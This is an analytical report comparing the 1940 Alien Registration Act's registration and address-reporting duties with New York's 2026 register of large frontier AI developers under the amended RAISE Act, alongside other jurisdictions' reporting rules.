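# Registering frontier AI developers: what the compliance record of the 1940 Alien Registration Act shows

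## What registration means, and what the 1940 Act required

The Alien Registration Act of 1940 required nearly every non-citizen in the United States to register with the federal government, give fingerprints and keep officials informed of their address. President Franklin D. Roosevelt signed it on 28 June 1940, when Europe was at war but the United States had not yet joined. Historians usually call it the Smith Act, after Howard W. Smith, the Virginia congressman who introduced it, and remember it mostly for another part, which made it a crime to advocate overthrowing the government by force. Registration was the larger undertaking. Almost five million people registered within months, but the government's record of their addresses later became badly out of date.

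From 1 January 2027, the largest companies that train the most powerful AI models will have a similar duty. They must file their details with New York and renew the filing every two years, under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). What does a compulsory register of people the state distrusted show about a register of AI developers?

Distrust of aliens was plain from the start. *Alien Menace* (1940), an American report reprinted in New Zealand's Waikato Times, carried Roosevelt's statement on signing the bill. He hoped that nobody would harass "loyal aliens" and promised that the government would deal vigorously with the disloyal. Both groups had to go through the same registration and answer the same questions, and the clerk recording the answers had no way to tell them apart.

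People who propose registers for AI have looked for precedents other than the 1940 Act. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) cites the US Food and Drug Administration's lists of food plants and medical devices, the European Union's chemicals register, a US register of products containing nuclear material, and the US programme that tracks who holds dangerous biological agents. These registers cover goods, substances and the sites that handle them, and in some ways they are a closer match for AI. The 1940 Act is a different kind of case because the government had to enrol a whole population at once, with no central list to start from, and the entries then had decades to go out of date.

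### Registration, licensing and reporting

Registration is a duty to give the government one's identity and other specified details. It does not depend on official approval. In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), the economist Milton Friedman, discussing trades and professions, described registration as an arrangement under which people who engage in some activity must list their names, with "no provision for denying the right to engage in the activity" to anyone willing to do so. In one of his examples, every taxi driver is on a list and displays a number in the cab, so a robbed passenger need only remember the number.

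A licence is permission, and the agency that grants it can also refuse. The usual example is nuclear power. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, a 2025 study of whether the US Constitution would allow AI licensing, uses it as one of its models and notes that a company needs a permit to build a reactor and then a licence to run it. The same approach to AI would require a government decision before a developer could train a model, release its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) or open access to outside customers.

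A government can move from registration to licensing in small steps. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes one way this could happen. Companies would first notify the government of planned training runs. As the risks rose, they would have to submit an assessment before each run, and eventually regulators might have to approve particular runs. The initial notice is close to registration, because the company can proceed once it has told the government, while the later approval is a licence.

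Friedman expected this drift and disliked it. He wrote that registration "tends to be the first step toward certification and licensure", because people already in a trade push for stricter entry rules to keep out competitors. His evidence came from trades such as barbering and pharmacy, whose members usually sat on their own licensing boards, and it is unclear how far it applies to an industry with a handful of large firms. But registration can lead to licensing without self-interested incumbents. McKernon and colleagues exclude licences and mandatory standards from their proposed register, yet list enabling the development of new regulation among its purposes. An AI company might reasonably wonder whether that exclusion would still hold in ten years.

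Incident reporting, unlike registration, is triggered by an event. In the bill that amended New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act), the New York State Senate (2026) gave developers seventy-two hours to report a "critical safety incident", such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. The seventy-two hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. California allows fifteen days, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. A developer with no incidents never files, so if incident reporting were the only duty, a state that had heard nothing from a company could not tell whether the company was safe, secretive or unknown to it.

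Under voluntary disclosure, each company decides whether to disclose anything at all. The major AI developers had begun to publish frameworks describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risks before any law required it. The New York State Senate acknowledged this in the findings that open its bill, but gave as a reason to legislate that not every developer was providing consistent and sufficient information. A voluntary framework can contain far more than a register entry, but it lacks a fixed list of questions that every developer must answer.

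Four more terms describe how a register performs. *Coverage* is the share of those required to register who are on the register. A *stale entry* is one that was correct when made but no longer is, unlike a false entry, which was wrong when made. A *change notice* is a duty to report a change, such as a new address or owner, within a set time. *Re-confirmation* is a duty to restate one's details at fixed intervals, whether or not they have changed. McKernon and colleagues propose it for AI, with developers confirming or correcting their entries twice a year.

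Coverage and staleness can change independently. Suppose a law requires 1,000 people to register and 950 do, so coverage is 95 per cent. If 300 of the 950 then move house without reporting it, coverage is still 95 per cent, but nearly a third of the addresses are out of date. An official who counts only enrolments will miss this.

New York's law supplies most of the AI definitions needed here. A *training run* is the computation that produces an AI model, and regulators measure it by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, which would take a machine performing a billion billion operations per second a little over three years. The count includes the original run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification by the developer. New York defines a *frontier developer* as a person who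 has trained such a model or has started to, where "person" includes companies, partnerships and associations but not government bodies. A *large frontier developer* is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. California uses the same compute and revenue thresholds. In New York, only large frontier developers have to register.

The 1940 Act fits Friedman's definition badly in one respect, because he was writing about people who register because of something they do. The Act required non-citizens to register because of their legal status, and they could escape the duty only by naturalising or leaving. An AI company comes under New York's law because it chose to train a very large model, and it is free to train a smaller one instead.

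### Why Congress acted in June 1940

Congress had refused for years to require non-citizens in general to register. It had tried general registration once, in a 1798 law that required white non-citizens to register with court clerks, and repealed that law in 1802. In 1892 it imposed registration and identity cards on Chinese residents alone. Justice Hugo Black described the later attempts in his opinion for the U.S. Supreme Court in *Hines v. Davidowitz* (1941), a case about a competing Pennsylvania registration law. He wrote that members introduced registration bills in every Congress for many years, and that opponents defeated them by arguing that such laws would expose non-citizens to indiscriminate questioning like that associated with police states. Fingerprinting was a particular obstacle because legislators could not agree whether to fingerprint only a minority or all Americans, according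 to *This Month in Immigration History*. That official history comes from BCIS, the bureau that succeeded the Immigration and Naturalization Service (INS), which ran the register.

The war in Europe changed how Congress voted. From September 1939, Americans worried that some foreigners in the country were agents of the belligerents, and that others worked in industry or served in the armed forces. When France collapsed within weeks in the spring of 1940, newspapers blamed a "fifth column", a hidden group that helps an enemy from inside. Time's *Attack From Within* (1940) treated the presence of Nazi-aligned Bunds, Communists and fascist "shirt" groups as already well known, and reported that the House had passed a bill to deport a west-coast maritime union leader. On 22 June, the day France signed its armistice with Germany, the House approved the final text of the registration bill by 382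 votes to 4.

Besides the alarm, there was an administrative reason to register non-citizens, since nobody in Washington had a list of them. The 1940 census would count them, but officials were not supposed to use it to identify individuals. According to BCIS, by the 1920s the immigration service's headquarters kept twenty-two separate sets of files, each with its own index, and clerks had to search them all to find everything on one person. Staff began merging the indexes in the 1930s but still had no central register of immigrants when the war began.

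The bill's sponsors removed provisions to get it passed. Smith told a House subcommittee in 1939 that he had tried to drop the features of earlier bills likely to cause the most controversy. The Senate then discarded the House text and wrote a substitute over about two weeks, with the Solicitor General and the head of the immigration service present. Emanuel Celler, a New York congressman who had written the minority report against the original bill, voted for the compromise as "the best to be had under the circumstances". He was most pleased that prosecutors would have to prove a wilful refusal to register.

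Justice Black described earlier bills that had proposed annual registration, an annual fee, and a photo identity card that the holder must show on demand. Pennsylvania had enacted most of this in 1939, with a one-dollar annual fee and a card to produce for any police officer. Congress adopted none of it for settled residents in the 1940 Act. In Black's reading, Congress was trying to "steer a middle path" between the need for information and an American tradition of not treating non-citizens as a group apart. Annual registration would have been a way to re-confirm the information on file. Congress dropped it along with the features that critics thought oppressive, and there is no sign in the record that anyone at the time considered how its absence would affect the accuracy of the files.

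The finished Act combined quite different measures. Title I was a sedition law that applied to citizens as well as aliens. It prohibited urging disloyalty in the armed forces, advocating the violent overthrow of the government, or joining a group that advocated it, with penalties of up to $10,000 or ten years in prison. Title II expanded the grounds for deportation to include, among other things, a conviction under Title I within five years of entering the country. Title III contained the registration scheme.

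People disagreed almost at once about how closely the register was tied to the Act's other titles. BCIS calls Title III the main thrust of the Act and says its object was a detailed inventory of the non-citizen population during a national emergency. Justice Harlan Stone, who dissented in *Hines* with two colleagues, thought its evident purpose was to help enforce the rest of the Act and prevent subversion by non-citizens. Stone's view of the purpose is more convincing, because the registration form asked whether a person had worked to advance the politics of a foreign government, which is unnecessary for an inventory.

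### What Title III required

Title III of the Act (U.S. Congress, 1940) has ten short sections, and section 31 sets out the basic duty. Every non-citizen aged fourteen or over who stayed in the United States for thirty days or longer had to apply for registration and be fingerprinted before the thirty days were up. A parent or guardian had to apply for a child under fourteen. Within thirty days of turning fourteen, the child had to register again in person and be fingerprinted. The law exempted younger children only from fingerprinting and applying in person, but summaries, including the National Archives' *Alien Registration Act of 1940* and newspapers at the time, often list them as excluded from registration.

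The Act exempted few people. Foreign government officials and their families did not have to register. The Commissioner of Immigration and Naturalization could write special rules for how some other groups registered, including seamen, holders of border-crossing cards, people in institutions, people under deportation orders and anyone not lawfully admitted for permanent residence. The duty to register applied to "every alien now or hereafter in the United States", including people who had entered illegally, and the first question Congress prescribed for the form was when and where the person had entered the country.

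Title II gave the Attorney General a new power to suspend the deportation of a person who had shown good moral character for five years, if removal would cause serious economic harm to a spouse, parent or minor child who was a citizen or a legal resident. People whose race barred them from entry or naturalisation were not eligible.

Sections 30 and 31 took effect on 27 August 1940, sixty days after the signing, and non-citizens already in the country had four months, until 26 December, to register. People arriving later with a visa did not have to register separately, because a consul abroad could no longer issue a visa without first registering the applicant and taking fingerprints in duplicate. The consulate kept one copy, and the other travelled with the visa to the port of arrival, where an inspector collected it and sent it to Washington. Congress had thus made registration part of a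 process that newcomers had to go through anyway. People already in the country had to come forward themselves, so coverage of that group depended on their willingness, their knowledge of the law and their fear of the penalty.

Aliens registered at post offices. Section 33 required every postmaster to register and fingerprint "any applicant". That wording left no room to refuse an applicant, and it is the clearest sign in the text that the Act created a registration system rather than a licensing one. In *Hines*, the federal government's lawyers explained that the government chose post offices to avoid any suggestion of police administration. Postmasters sent the forms and fingerprints to the Department of Justice.

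Section 34 required registrants to give the date and place of their entry, the activities they had engaged in and intended to engage in, the length of time they expected to stay, and their criminal record, if any. It also allowed the Commissioner to add "such additional matters" as the Attorney General approved, and officials used that power within two months. The published form had fifteen questions, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's 1940 report *Plans Completed for Alien Registration Beginning Aug 27 Witch Hunt Barred*. They covered club memberships, military training and aliases. The fifteenth asked whether, within the past five years, the registrant had been active in organisations devoted even in part to furthering the political activities or public policy of a foreign government.

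Registrants answered under oath, which the postal clerk who took down their answers could administer. The records were to be "secret and confidential", and JTA told its readers that they would be confidential except to the Department of Justice. But the statute let the Commissioner, with the Attorney General's approval, open the records to any persons or agencies he designated. Registrants therefore had no guarantee about which parts of the government might read their answers, or that the answers would stay closed to their neighbours and employers.

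Title III did not require anyone to carry proof of registration. BCIS writes that each registrant had to carry a receipt, but officials running the programme told JTA in 1940 that there was no such duty, and the Supreme Court in 1941 listed its absence among the differences between the federal law and Pennsylvania's. The mistake probably comes from assuming that a later requirement already applied in 1940. Non-citizens aged eighteen and over must now carry their proof, as the Congressional Research Service's *Alien Registration Requirements* (2026) explains.

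### Two address duties in section 35

Section 35 was meant to keep the register current. It is three sentences long, and the first two impose different duties on different people.

A registrant who was "a resident of the United States" had to send the Commissioner a change notice with the new address within five days of every move. Other registrants, in practice mostly temporary visitors, had to re-confirm their address with the Commissioner "at the expiration of each three months' period of residence", whether or not they had moved. For a registered child, both duties fell to the parent or guardian.

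Section 35 set different reporting rules for settled residents and visitors. For example, a machinist who has settled in Detroit, registers in October 1940 and lives in the same house for ten years has nothing further to report. If he moves in 1943, he must send one letter within five days. A visitor who registers the same week and spends nine months in one New York boarding house must send three letters, one every three months, each with the same address. If she changes boarding houses in the second week, she need not report it until the first three months are up.

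Many accounts blur the two reporting rules. JTA reported that the five-day notice applied to all registrants. BCIS gives five days for residents and "within 90 days for nonresident aliens", which suggests that nonresidents simply had longer to report a move. The Congressional Research Service mentions only that registrants had to report address changes. A newspaper notice from the period, *Instructions Given Registered Aliens*, correctly told permanent residents to write within five days of a move and temporary residents to write every three months even if nothing had changed.

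Blurring the rules for residents and visitors hides the most important choice in the Act's design, which determined what officials could conclude when they received no letter. If a resident's file contained no letter after 1940, he had either not moved or moved and broken the law, and officials could not tell which from the file. If a visitor's file contained no letter after three months, she had left the country, fallen behind or disappeared, and a clerk had reason to ask in any of those cases. Requiring people to re-confirm their addresses makes a missing letter informative, although somebody still has to watch for it. The 1940 Act required this of the people who would mostly be gone within a year or so, but not of the millions who would stay.

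Congress may have had a sensible reason not to require everyone to report every three months. Five million people doing so would have meant twenty million letters a year to an agency still consolidating its card indexes, and the defeated annual-registration bills had shown how much settled residents would resent it. But Congress did not define "resident". Section 38 defines only "United States" and "Commissioner", and section 35 uses the phrase "period of residence" for non-residents. A person in the country on uncertain terms could not have worked out from the statute alone which duty applied.

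### The penalties

Section 36 graded the punishments by what the person had failed to do.

| Offence | Who could commit it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Wilfully failing or refusing to register or give fingerprints | The non-citizen, or the parent or guardian of a child | $1,000, six months in prison, or both |
| Failing to give written notice of a change of address | The non-citizen, or the parent or guardian | $100, thirty days in prison, or both |
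| Knowingly making false statements in an application, or registering by fraud | The non-citizen, or the parent or guardian | $1,000, six months in prison, or both; also deportation for a non-citizen convicted within five years of entry |

The fine for failing to update a registration was a tenth of the fine for never registering. This seems fair as a judgement of blame, but it was a weak incentive, because residents who forgot to write in were also the least likely to be noticed.

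To convict someone of failing to register, a prosecutor had to prove wilfulness, a safeguard Celler had praised. The address offence does not mention wilfulness, so on its face a person who simply forgot to report a move could go to jail for thirty days. Contemporaries missed this difference, and even Justice Stone described the penalties for not reporting a move as applying to wilful non-compliance. The jail term remains in force, but later law softened the rule where the penalty is removal from the country. The Congressional Research Service reports that a non-citizen who misses an address notice, now due within ten days of a move, can face removal unless they show that the failure was reasonably excusable or not wilful.

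The same clause punished only the failure to give notice of a "change of address". A visitor who stayed in one boarding house and skipped her quarterly letter had broken section 35 but had no change of address to report. The newspaper notice warned temporary residents that they too faced the fine (and gave the jail term as three months, triple the term in the Act). The government could have argued that the clause covered them, but a defence lawyer would have had good grounds in the text to argue otherwise. The quarterly duty was much easier to check from the files than the duty to report a move, but Congress had attached no clear penalty to it.

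## The registration duties AI developers face today

New York's register of AI developers is based on section 1428 of the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of the Act in December 2025 but complained in a memorandum that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. In March 2026, before any of the article had taken effect, she signed an amendment that replaced all of it and gave section 1428 its present wording. The new text follows California's frontier AI law, SB 53, on many points, though *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from another law firm, described other provisions as a marked departure. One difference is that California has no register.

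The section requires large frontier developers to file a "disclosure statement" with an office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. The word "registration" appears only in a clause about shareholders, but state officials also use it for this duty. The term is accurate because the filing takes effect without anyone's approval.

### What section 1428 requires

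Section 1428 bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York, even in part, unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the office's costs. The Act defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification or copying. A large frontier developer that trains its models in Texas and sells access to a hospital in Buffalo would therefore have to file.

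The company's right to operate depends on filing this statement, as it would on holding a licence, but the office has no stated ground for turning a developer away. A company with a reckless safety record can file as easily as a careful one. Postmasters in 1940 likewise had to accept the form from "any applicant". The office can penalise a false or missing statement, and it could presumably treat a half-empty form as no filing at all.

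The duty to register can arise before a model exists. New York counts a company as a frontier developer from the start of training, based on the computing power it intends to use, so a large company should file before the run begins, not when it releases the model. A lawyer could object that New York's Act defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than the threshold amount, which is not true of a half-finished model. This objection is weak because the Act also refers to intended computing power, but the wording does not rule it out.

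The $500 million revenue test applies on a different schedule because it is based on the preceding calendar year. A developer that first passes that figure during 2027 becomes "large" on 1 January 2028, possibly in the middle of a training run. The section gives it no grace period, whereas non-citizens arriving in 1940 had thirty days to register.

The contents of the statement are modest. The New York State Senate listed them in the bill:

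- the developer's identity and every name under which it does business
- the address of its principal place of business and of each office in New York
- its owners, on terms that depend on whether the company is private or public
- names and contact details for a first, second and third point of contact, who must receive inquiries from the office and other government bodies

The ownership rule requires more disclosure from private companies than from public ones. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement must name everyone who beneficially owns 5 per cent or more, or did so in the past five years. If the company is publicly traded, the statement must name only those who own 50 per cent or more, and few public companies have such an owner unless they are subsidiaries. A private developer with eight investors above the 5 per cent line would list all eight, but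 might list nobody after going public. The drafters may have asked for so little from public companies because securities law already requires disclosure of large holdings in American ones. Even so, the register will show less about who controls the leading developers that are publicly traded than about who controls the private ones.

The list does not require a developer to name its frontier models, state how much computing power it used or give the location of its data centres. Yet under the renewal rule, a transfer of "ownership of the frontier model" requires a new statement, even if the old one never mentioned the model. The office may be able to require these details, because the statement must contain "all the information required by the office" and section 1429 lets the office adopt regulations and consider additional reporting requirements. In 1940 immigration officials used a similar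 power within two months.

### Renewal, costs and the public list

A developer must renew its statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes hands or there is a material change to the information it reported. The Act calls all of these renewal, and so joins re-confirmation and change notice in one duty. Settled residents under the 1940 Act owed only change notices. A New York official who finds a statement more than two years old knows at once that something is wrong, whatever has happened at the company. (Two years may be a long time in this industry, but that is a question about the interval and not about the mechanism.)

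The duty to report changes is looser than the five-day rule of 1940, because section 1428 sets no number of days and does not define "material". On a strict reading, a developer whose details have materially changed no longer has a "current" statement and is in breach from the day of the change. If a company moved its headquarters on 1 March and filed the new address on 30 April, it would probably argue that it had renewed within a reasonable time, while the office could count sixty days of default. A short regulation could settle the question.

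The Act has no procedure for leaving the register. A developer whose revenue falls below the threshold, or that stops work on frontier models, can let its statement expire. The office would then have to find out whether the company was no longer covered or was ignoring the law. With few companies on the register, the office can do this by phone if one of the company's three contacts still works there.

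The department also charges registrants "pro rata shares" of the cost of administering the whole Act, including incident reporting, but the bill leaves open whether the shares depend on revenue, computing power or a simple head count. If the office cost $6 million a year and split that cost equally among six developers, each would pay $1 million. If one of them never registered, the other five would each pay $1.2 million. Each registrant therefore has a financial reason to tell the office about a competitor that hasn't registered. The 1940 scheme had no annual fee and gave non-citizens no comparable reason to report one another.

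The shares should also protect New York from the shortage of money and staff for AI work that is common among state governments. In a November 2026 survey by the National Association of Chief Information Officers, 56 per cent of respondents had no dedicated AI budget and 75 per cent saw too few staff as a major challenge, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). The respondents manage their states' own use of AI, so these figures are only a rough guide to how a regulator would fare.

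The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contacts' details. A journalist or a rival can compare the list with the companies known to train very large models and ask about any that are missing. Outsiders could not check coverage this way in 1940, when the files were confidential by default.

### The penalties for not filing

Two authorities can penalise developers under the Act, and it is unclear whether both can act against a company that fails to register.

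The office's own penalty certainly applies. After notice and a hearing, the office can charge $1,000 for each day that a developer fails to file a required statement or correct false information, and it can recover any unpaid share of costs. It does not have to go to court first. The section has no exception for honest mistakes, unlike the Act's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk, which exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. However, because the penalty is charged by the day, a company that corrects an error quickly pays little.

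For a company of this size, $1,000 a day is a small sum, amounting to $365,000 for a full year of default. A developer that only just meets the revenue test takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the penalty is less than 0.1 per cent of its revenue. The attorney general can seek far more in a civil action, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The daily penalty would take nearly three years to reach $1 million.

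The text supports two readings on whether the attorney general's penalties apply to a missing disclosure statement. The penalties apply when a large frontier developer "fails to publish or transmit a compliant document" required by the article. A disclosure statement is a document, and a company that files one through a website has transmitted it. Section 1428 also describes its daily penalty as additional to any other penalty under the article. The attorney general's penalties are the only others in the article, so that wording would have little effect if they could never apply to the same failure.

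On the other hand, the Act is fairly consistent in its verbs. Developers "publish" safety frameworks and transparency reports, "transmit" quarterly summaries of risk assessments and "file" disclosure statements. A court could conclude that "publish or transmit" covers only the first two groups and that the legislature gave registration its own, milder penalty. The wording on additional penalties might then apply only to a company that had broken several rules at once.

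The text seems to me to slightly favour the broader reading, but no court has considered it and the Act is not yet in force. Press accounts have oversimplified the point. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) mentioned the $1 million fine alongside the portal in its headline, but also reported that a state spokesperson would not give specifics about action against companies that fail to register. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) more cautiously described the attorney general as suing over unsubmitted reports and the office as penalising certain disclosure violations.

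The penalty clause also contains drafting errors. It applies to anyone who operates a "large frontier model" in part in New York without a current statement, but the Act defines "large frontier developer" and "frontier model", not "large frontier model". The clause also omits the words "in whole or" from the phrase used in the prohibition. A judge would very likely read the clause as the drafters meant it. Still, the 1940 penalty for visitors who skipped their quarterly letters had a similar gap, and New York can correct its clause before anyone has to litigate it.

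### How New York started the register

New York had no office to receive the statements when the law passed, and has since set up the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) to receive them. Its first full-time employee was Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had headed compliance at the AI security company Theta Lake (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Governor Hochul named him deputy director on 21 September 2026. DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November for filings due by 1 January 2027.

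Large developers had a little over seven weeks to register, against four months for non-citizens in 1940. The shorter period is not unreasonable, because the companies have legal departments and there are few of them, while the earlier programme had to reach people in every county who might not read English. The risk for New York is that a company may not realise the law applies to it, most likely because it has only recently passed the revenue threshold or because it trains models far from the state.

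Attorney General Letitia James announced a second team, the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit (ASSET), on 17 November. It will lead enforcement of the Act and is headed by Cristy Phillips, formerly a special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division. EconoTimes reported that the unit was still hiring. It will also handle chatbot laws, intimate images made with AI and online scams, so registration will be a small part of its work.

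Hochul also launched a research centre at the State University of New York at Binghamton, with $55 million in donations and capital funding, to evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review safety frameworks. These plans give the state people who can judge what registered companies publish. The Act has no procedure for finding a company that never files. Reports of such companies are most likely to come from the press, competitors and employees, and James's office had already publicised a whistleblower portal for technology workers in September.

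As of November, no company was publicly known to have registered. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) observed that neither the law nor the state's announcement named a covered company. Chip Dispatch wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic would have to register, a sound inference from their size, but did not report that either had done so. EconoTimes and StateScoop, writing a week after the portal opened, also named no registrants. We can infer little about compliance from this, since no company can be in default before 1 January.

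### Registration and reporting in other laws

New York also imposes reporting duties on some of the companies that must register. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, a large frontier developer must send DIGIT a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. All frontier developers, whatever their revenue, must report critical safety incidents. The attorney general's penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller one that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under the article.

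The quarterly summaries partly make up for the long gap between renewals, because DIGIT has a reason to call if a registered company that normally sends them stops. A missing summary is an imperfect signal, since the duty concerns "any assessment" and a company that carried out none might claim to have nothing to send.

California requires frontier AI developers to report to the state but keeps no register of them. Its law and New York's have identical requirements for safety frameworks and transparency reports and use the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. California also requires developers to send quarterly summaries of internal-use assessments to its Office of Emergency Services. The state knows about the developers that report, but officials have to work out for themselves which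 others should be reporting.

Illinois joins them at the start of 2027. Chip Dispatch describes the state's law, SB 315, as similar to California's with the addition of independent safety audits. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three states and groups their laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Based on these descriptions, Illinois belongs with the reporting laws, though an audit also gives the state an outsider's check on the company's account, which neither a report nor a register entry provides.

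The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, comes closer to registration, but it registers models rather than companies. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after its general-purpose model meets the test for "systemic risk", or after learning that it will. The Act presumes that a model meets the test once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of New York's figure, and sets no revenue threshold. The provider can argue in the notice that its model is an exception, and the Commission can reject that argument. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk. The notice has no expiry date, so the list depends on providers and officials to keep it accurate.

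China in practice licenses public generative AI services, under this report's definitions, although its written rules resemble registration. Officials review and test the services before their public launch, and a service that fails cannot open. The rules, from 2022 and 2023, require a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of shaping opinion or mobilising people to carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. The 2022 rules give companies ten working days after the service starts to file, and ten working days to report any changes.

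Vietnam's AI law, which took effect in March 2026, requires providers to classify their own systems by risk and notify the science ministry of any they rate medium or high. The provider's own judgement therefore determines whether it has anything to file. New York's test uses computing power and revenue, which outsiders can at least try to estimate.

| Law and filing | Who files | When | Maximum penalty | Kind of duty |
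|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, disclosure statement | Large frontier developers | Before operating; again every two years, on transfer of the model or on material change | $1,000 a day from DIGIT; possibly the attorney general's penalties too | Registration |
| New York, internal-use risk summary | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or as agreed | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Reporting |
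| New York, incident report | All frontier developers | Within 72 hours | As above, for large developers only | Reporting |
| California SB 53, risk summary | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or as agreed | $1 million per violation | Reporting |
| California SB 53, incident report | All frontier developers | Within 15 days | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | Reporting |
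| EU AI Act, model notification | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Within two weeks of meeting the test or learning that the model will | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Registration of models |
| China, algorithm filing | Providers of public services that can influence opinion | Within ten working days of launch under the 2022 rules; earlier in practice for generative AI | 100,000 yuan under the 2022 rules, besides suspension | Licensing in practice |

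Of the duties in the table, only New York's disclosure statement identifies the company's owners and expires on a fixed date. Its weakness is the low penalty for not filing. A New York developer with $10 billion in worldwide turnover that stayed off the register for a year would owe DIGIT $365,000, while a European provider of the same size could be fined up to $300 million for failing to notify.

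The federal proposals that attracted attention in 2026 dealt with matters other than registration. The Great American AI Act, which StateScoop described in November as still a discussion draft, would authorise $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and override state AI laws. A bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. That ability may be more useful in an emergency than a list of addresses, but a government would need to know whom to call before it could order a shutdown, and the three contacts in New York's statement are there for that purpose.

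## How nearly five million people were registered in 1940

In the summer of 1940 the federal government had sixty days to prepare to register the country's non-citizens and could only guess how many there were, whereas New York can probably name most of the companies it expects to file. The INS created an Alien Registration Division and put Earl G. Harrison, a Philadelphia lawyer, in charge. JTA reported that Harrison had accepted only on condition that nobody would turn the programme into a "witch hunt", and he repeated the point in public for months.

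Harrison's division had 55 employees when registration opened on 27 August, so other agencies did most of the early work. BCIS reports that the Census Bureau and the Social Security Board helped prepare the forms, the FBI helped write the fingerprinting instructions, and the Post Office dealt with the public. The Government Printing Office printed and shipped almost 40 million forms, about eight for each person who eventually registered. According to the National Archives' *Alien Registration (AR-2) Forms*, a full set included a specimen form with instructions, the registration form, a sheet for longer answers, a receipt and a fingerprint card.

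### From sample form to receipt card

Registrants saw the questions before they had to answer them. In mid-August the country's 45,000 post offices began giving out sample forms in Italian, German, Russian, Polish, Spanish and Yiddish, according to Time's *I (have, have not)*. People could take the sample home and fill it in using their own papers. Many must have needed to consult them, because the fifteen questions asked for details such as the port, date and ship of their last arrival, their employer's address and any arrests.

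They then had to take the sample to a registration office in person. There were about 7,500 offices, in first-class and county-seat post offices, according to JTA's *Justice Department Takes Over Alien Registration Work*. Officials put most of Pittsburgh's twelve offices in schools to give people more privacy, and opened them from 10 a.m. to 8 p.m. every day except Sunday, according to The Pittsburgh Press' *Alien Listing Begins Tuesday* (1940). The Pittsburgh Press' *Hour Schedule Set for Alien Registration* (1940) reported that the local supervisor wanted women and children to come before 4 p.m., leaving the evening for people with jobs.

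At the counter, a clerk asked the questions aloud, wrote the answers on the official form and took the registrant's fingerprints. Clerks had instructions not to question registrants further about their answers. This kept the queue moving and made the visit less like a police interview, but it meant the government accepted what people said and postponed any checking.

Staff in Washington inspected, numbered, coded and microfilmed each form. They sent the fingerprint card to the FBI, which checked for a criminal record, and mailed the registrant a receipt showing their name, address, registration number and right index fingerprint. BCIS says that the division received an average of 30,000 documents a day during the registration period. Over 122 days, that would be under 3.7 million, well short of the number of people who registered but almost exactly the number officials had expected. The 30,000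 may be a planning figure that later writers mistook for a measured one.

The clerical work continued after the registration drive ended. The division had 771 employees by 15 January 1941 and peaked at 985 in July, about seven months after the deadline. BCIS gives no total cost for the programme, and the division's payroll alone would understate it because the Post Office and other agencies supplied much of the labour.

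According to JTA, Harrison said just after the 26 December deadline that fewer than half of the registrants had received their cards and that the rest would take about six weeks. BCIS says the division finished on 15 March 1941, about eleven weeks after the deadline. The Department of Justice (1941) announced in May that it had mailed nearly 4.9 million cards, and the later date may reflect a second mailing.

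That second mailing was necessary because many cards came back. GAO's *Homeland Security* (2002), a review by Congress's audit office that includes a history of the register, reports that the Post Office returned 480,000 of about 5 million cards, or nearly one in ten. The INS mailed those again, and 160,000 came back a second time, about one in thirty of the original total. Some of the owners had presumably moved without telling anyone. For others, the address may have been wrong, since a clerk had written it by hand and a typist in Washington had then copied it.

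Because of the delay, more than two million people who had obeyed the law had no card to show. Harrison warned "local officials, employers and others" that no federal regulation required non-citizens to show a card to anyone except federal officers. Presumably some officials and employers were already asking to see one.

### The campaign to reach registrants

Harrison began the campaign on 7 August with a talk on NBC radio, telling non-citizens that registering was straightforward and confidential (Harrison (1940), in *The Alien Registration Act of 1940*). He also told citizens that they had a duty to protect law-abiding non-citizens from blame for what a disloyal minority did (JTA, *Harrison Warns Against Persecuting Loyal Aliens*, 1940).

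Later publicity included a CBS programme from September called "Good Guests of America" and a speech in which Frank W. Kuehl told a German-speaking audience that they had no reason to fear registration (Wyoming History Day's *Joseph C. O'Mahoney*, a guide to a senator's papers). In October the government sent newspapers a document that combined reassurance with warnings about penalties and fraud (Department of Justice's *Publicity for the Alien Registration Program of 1940* (1940)).

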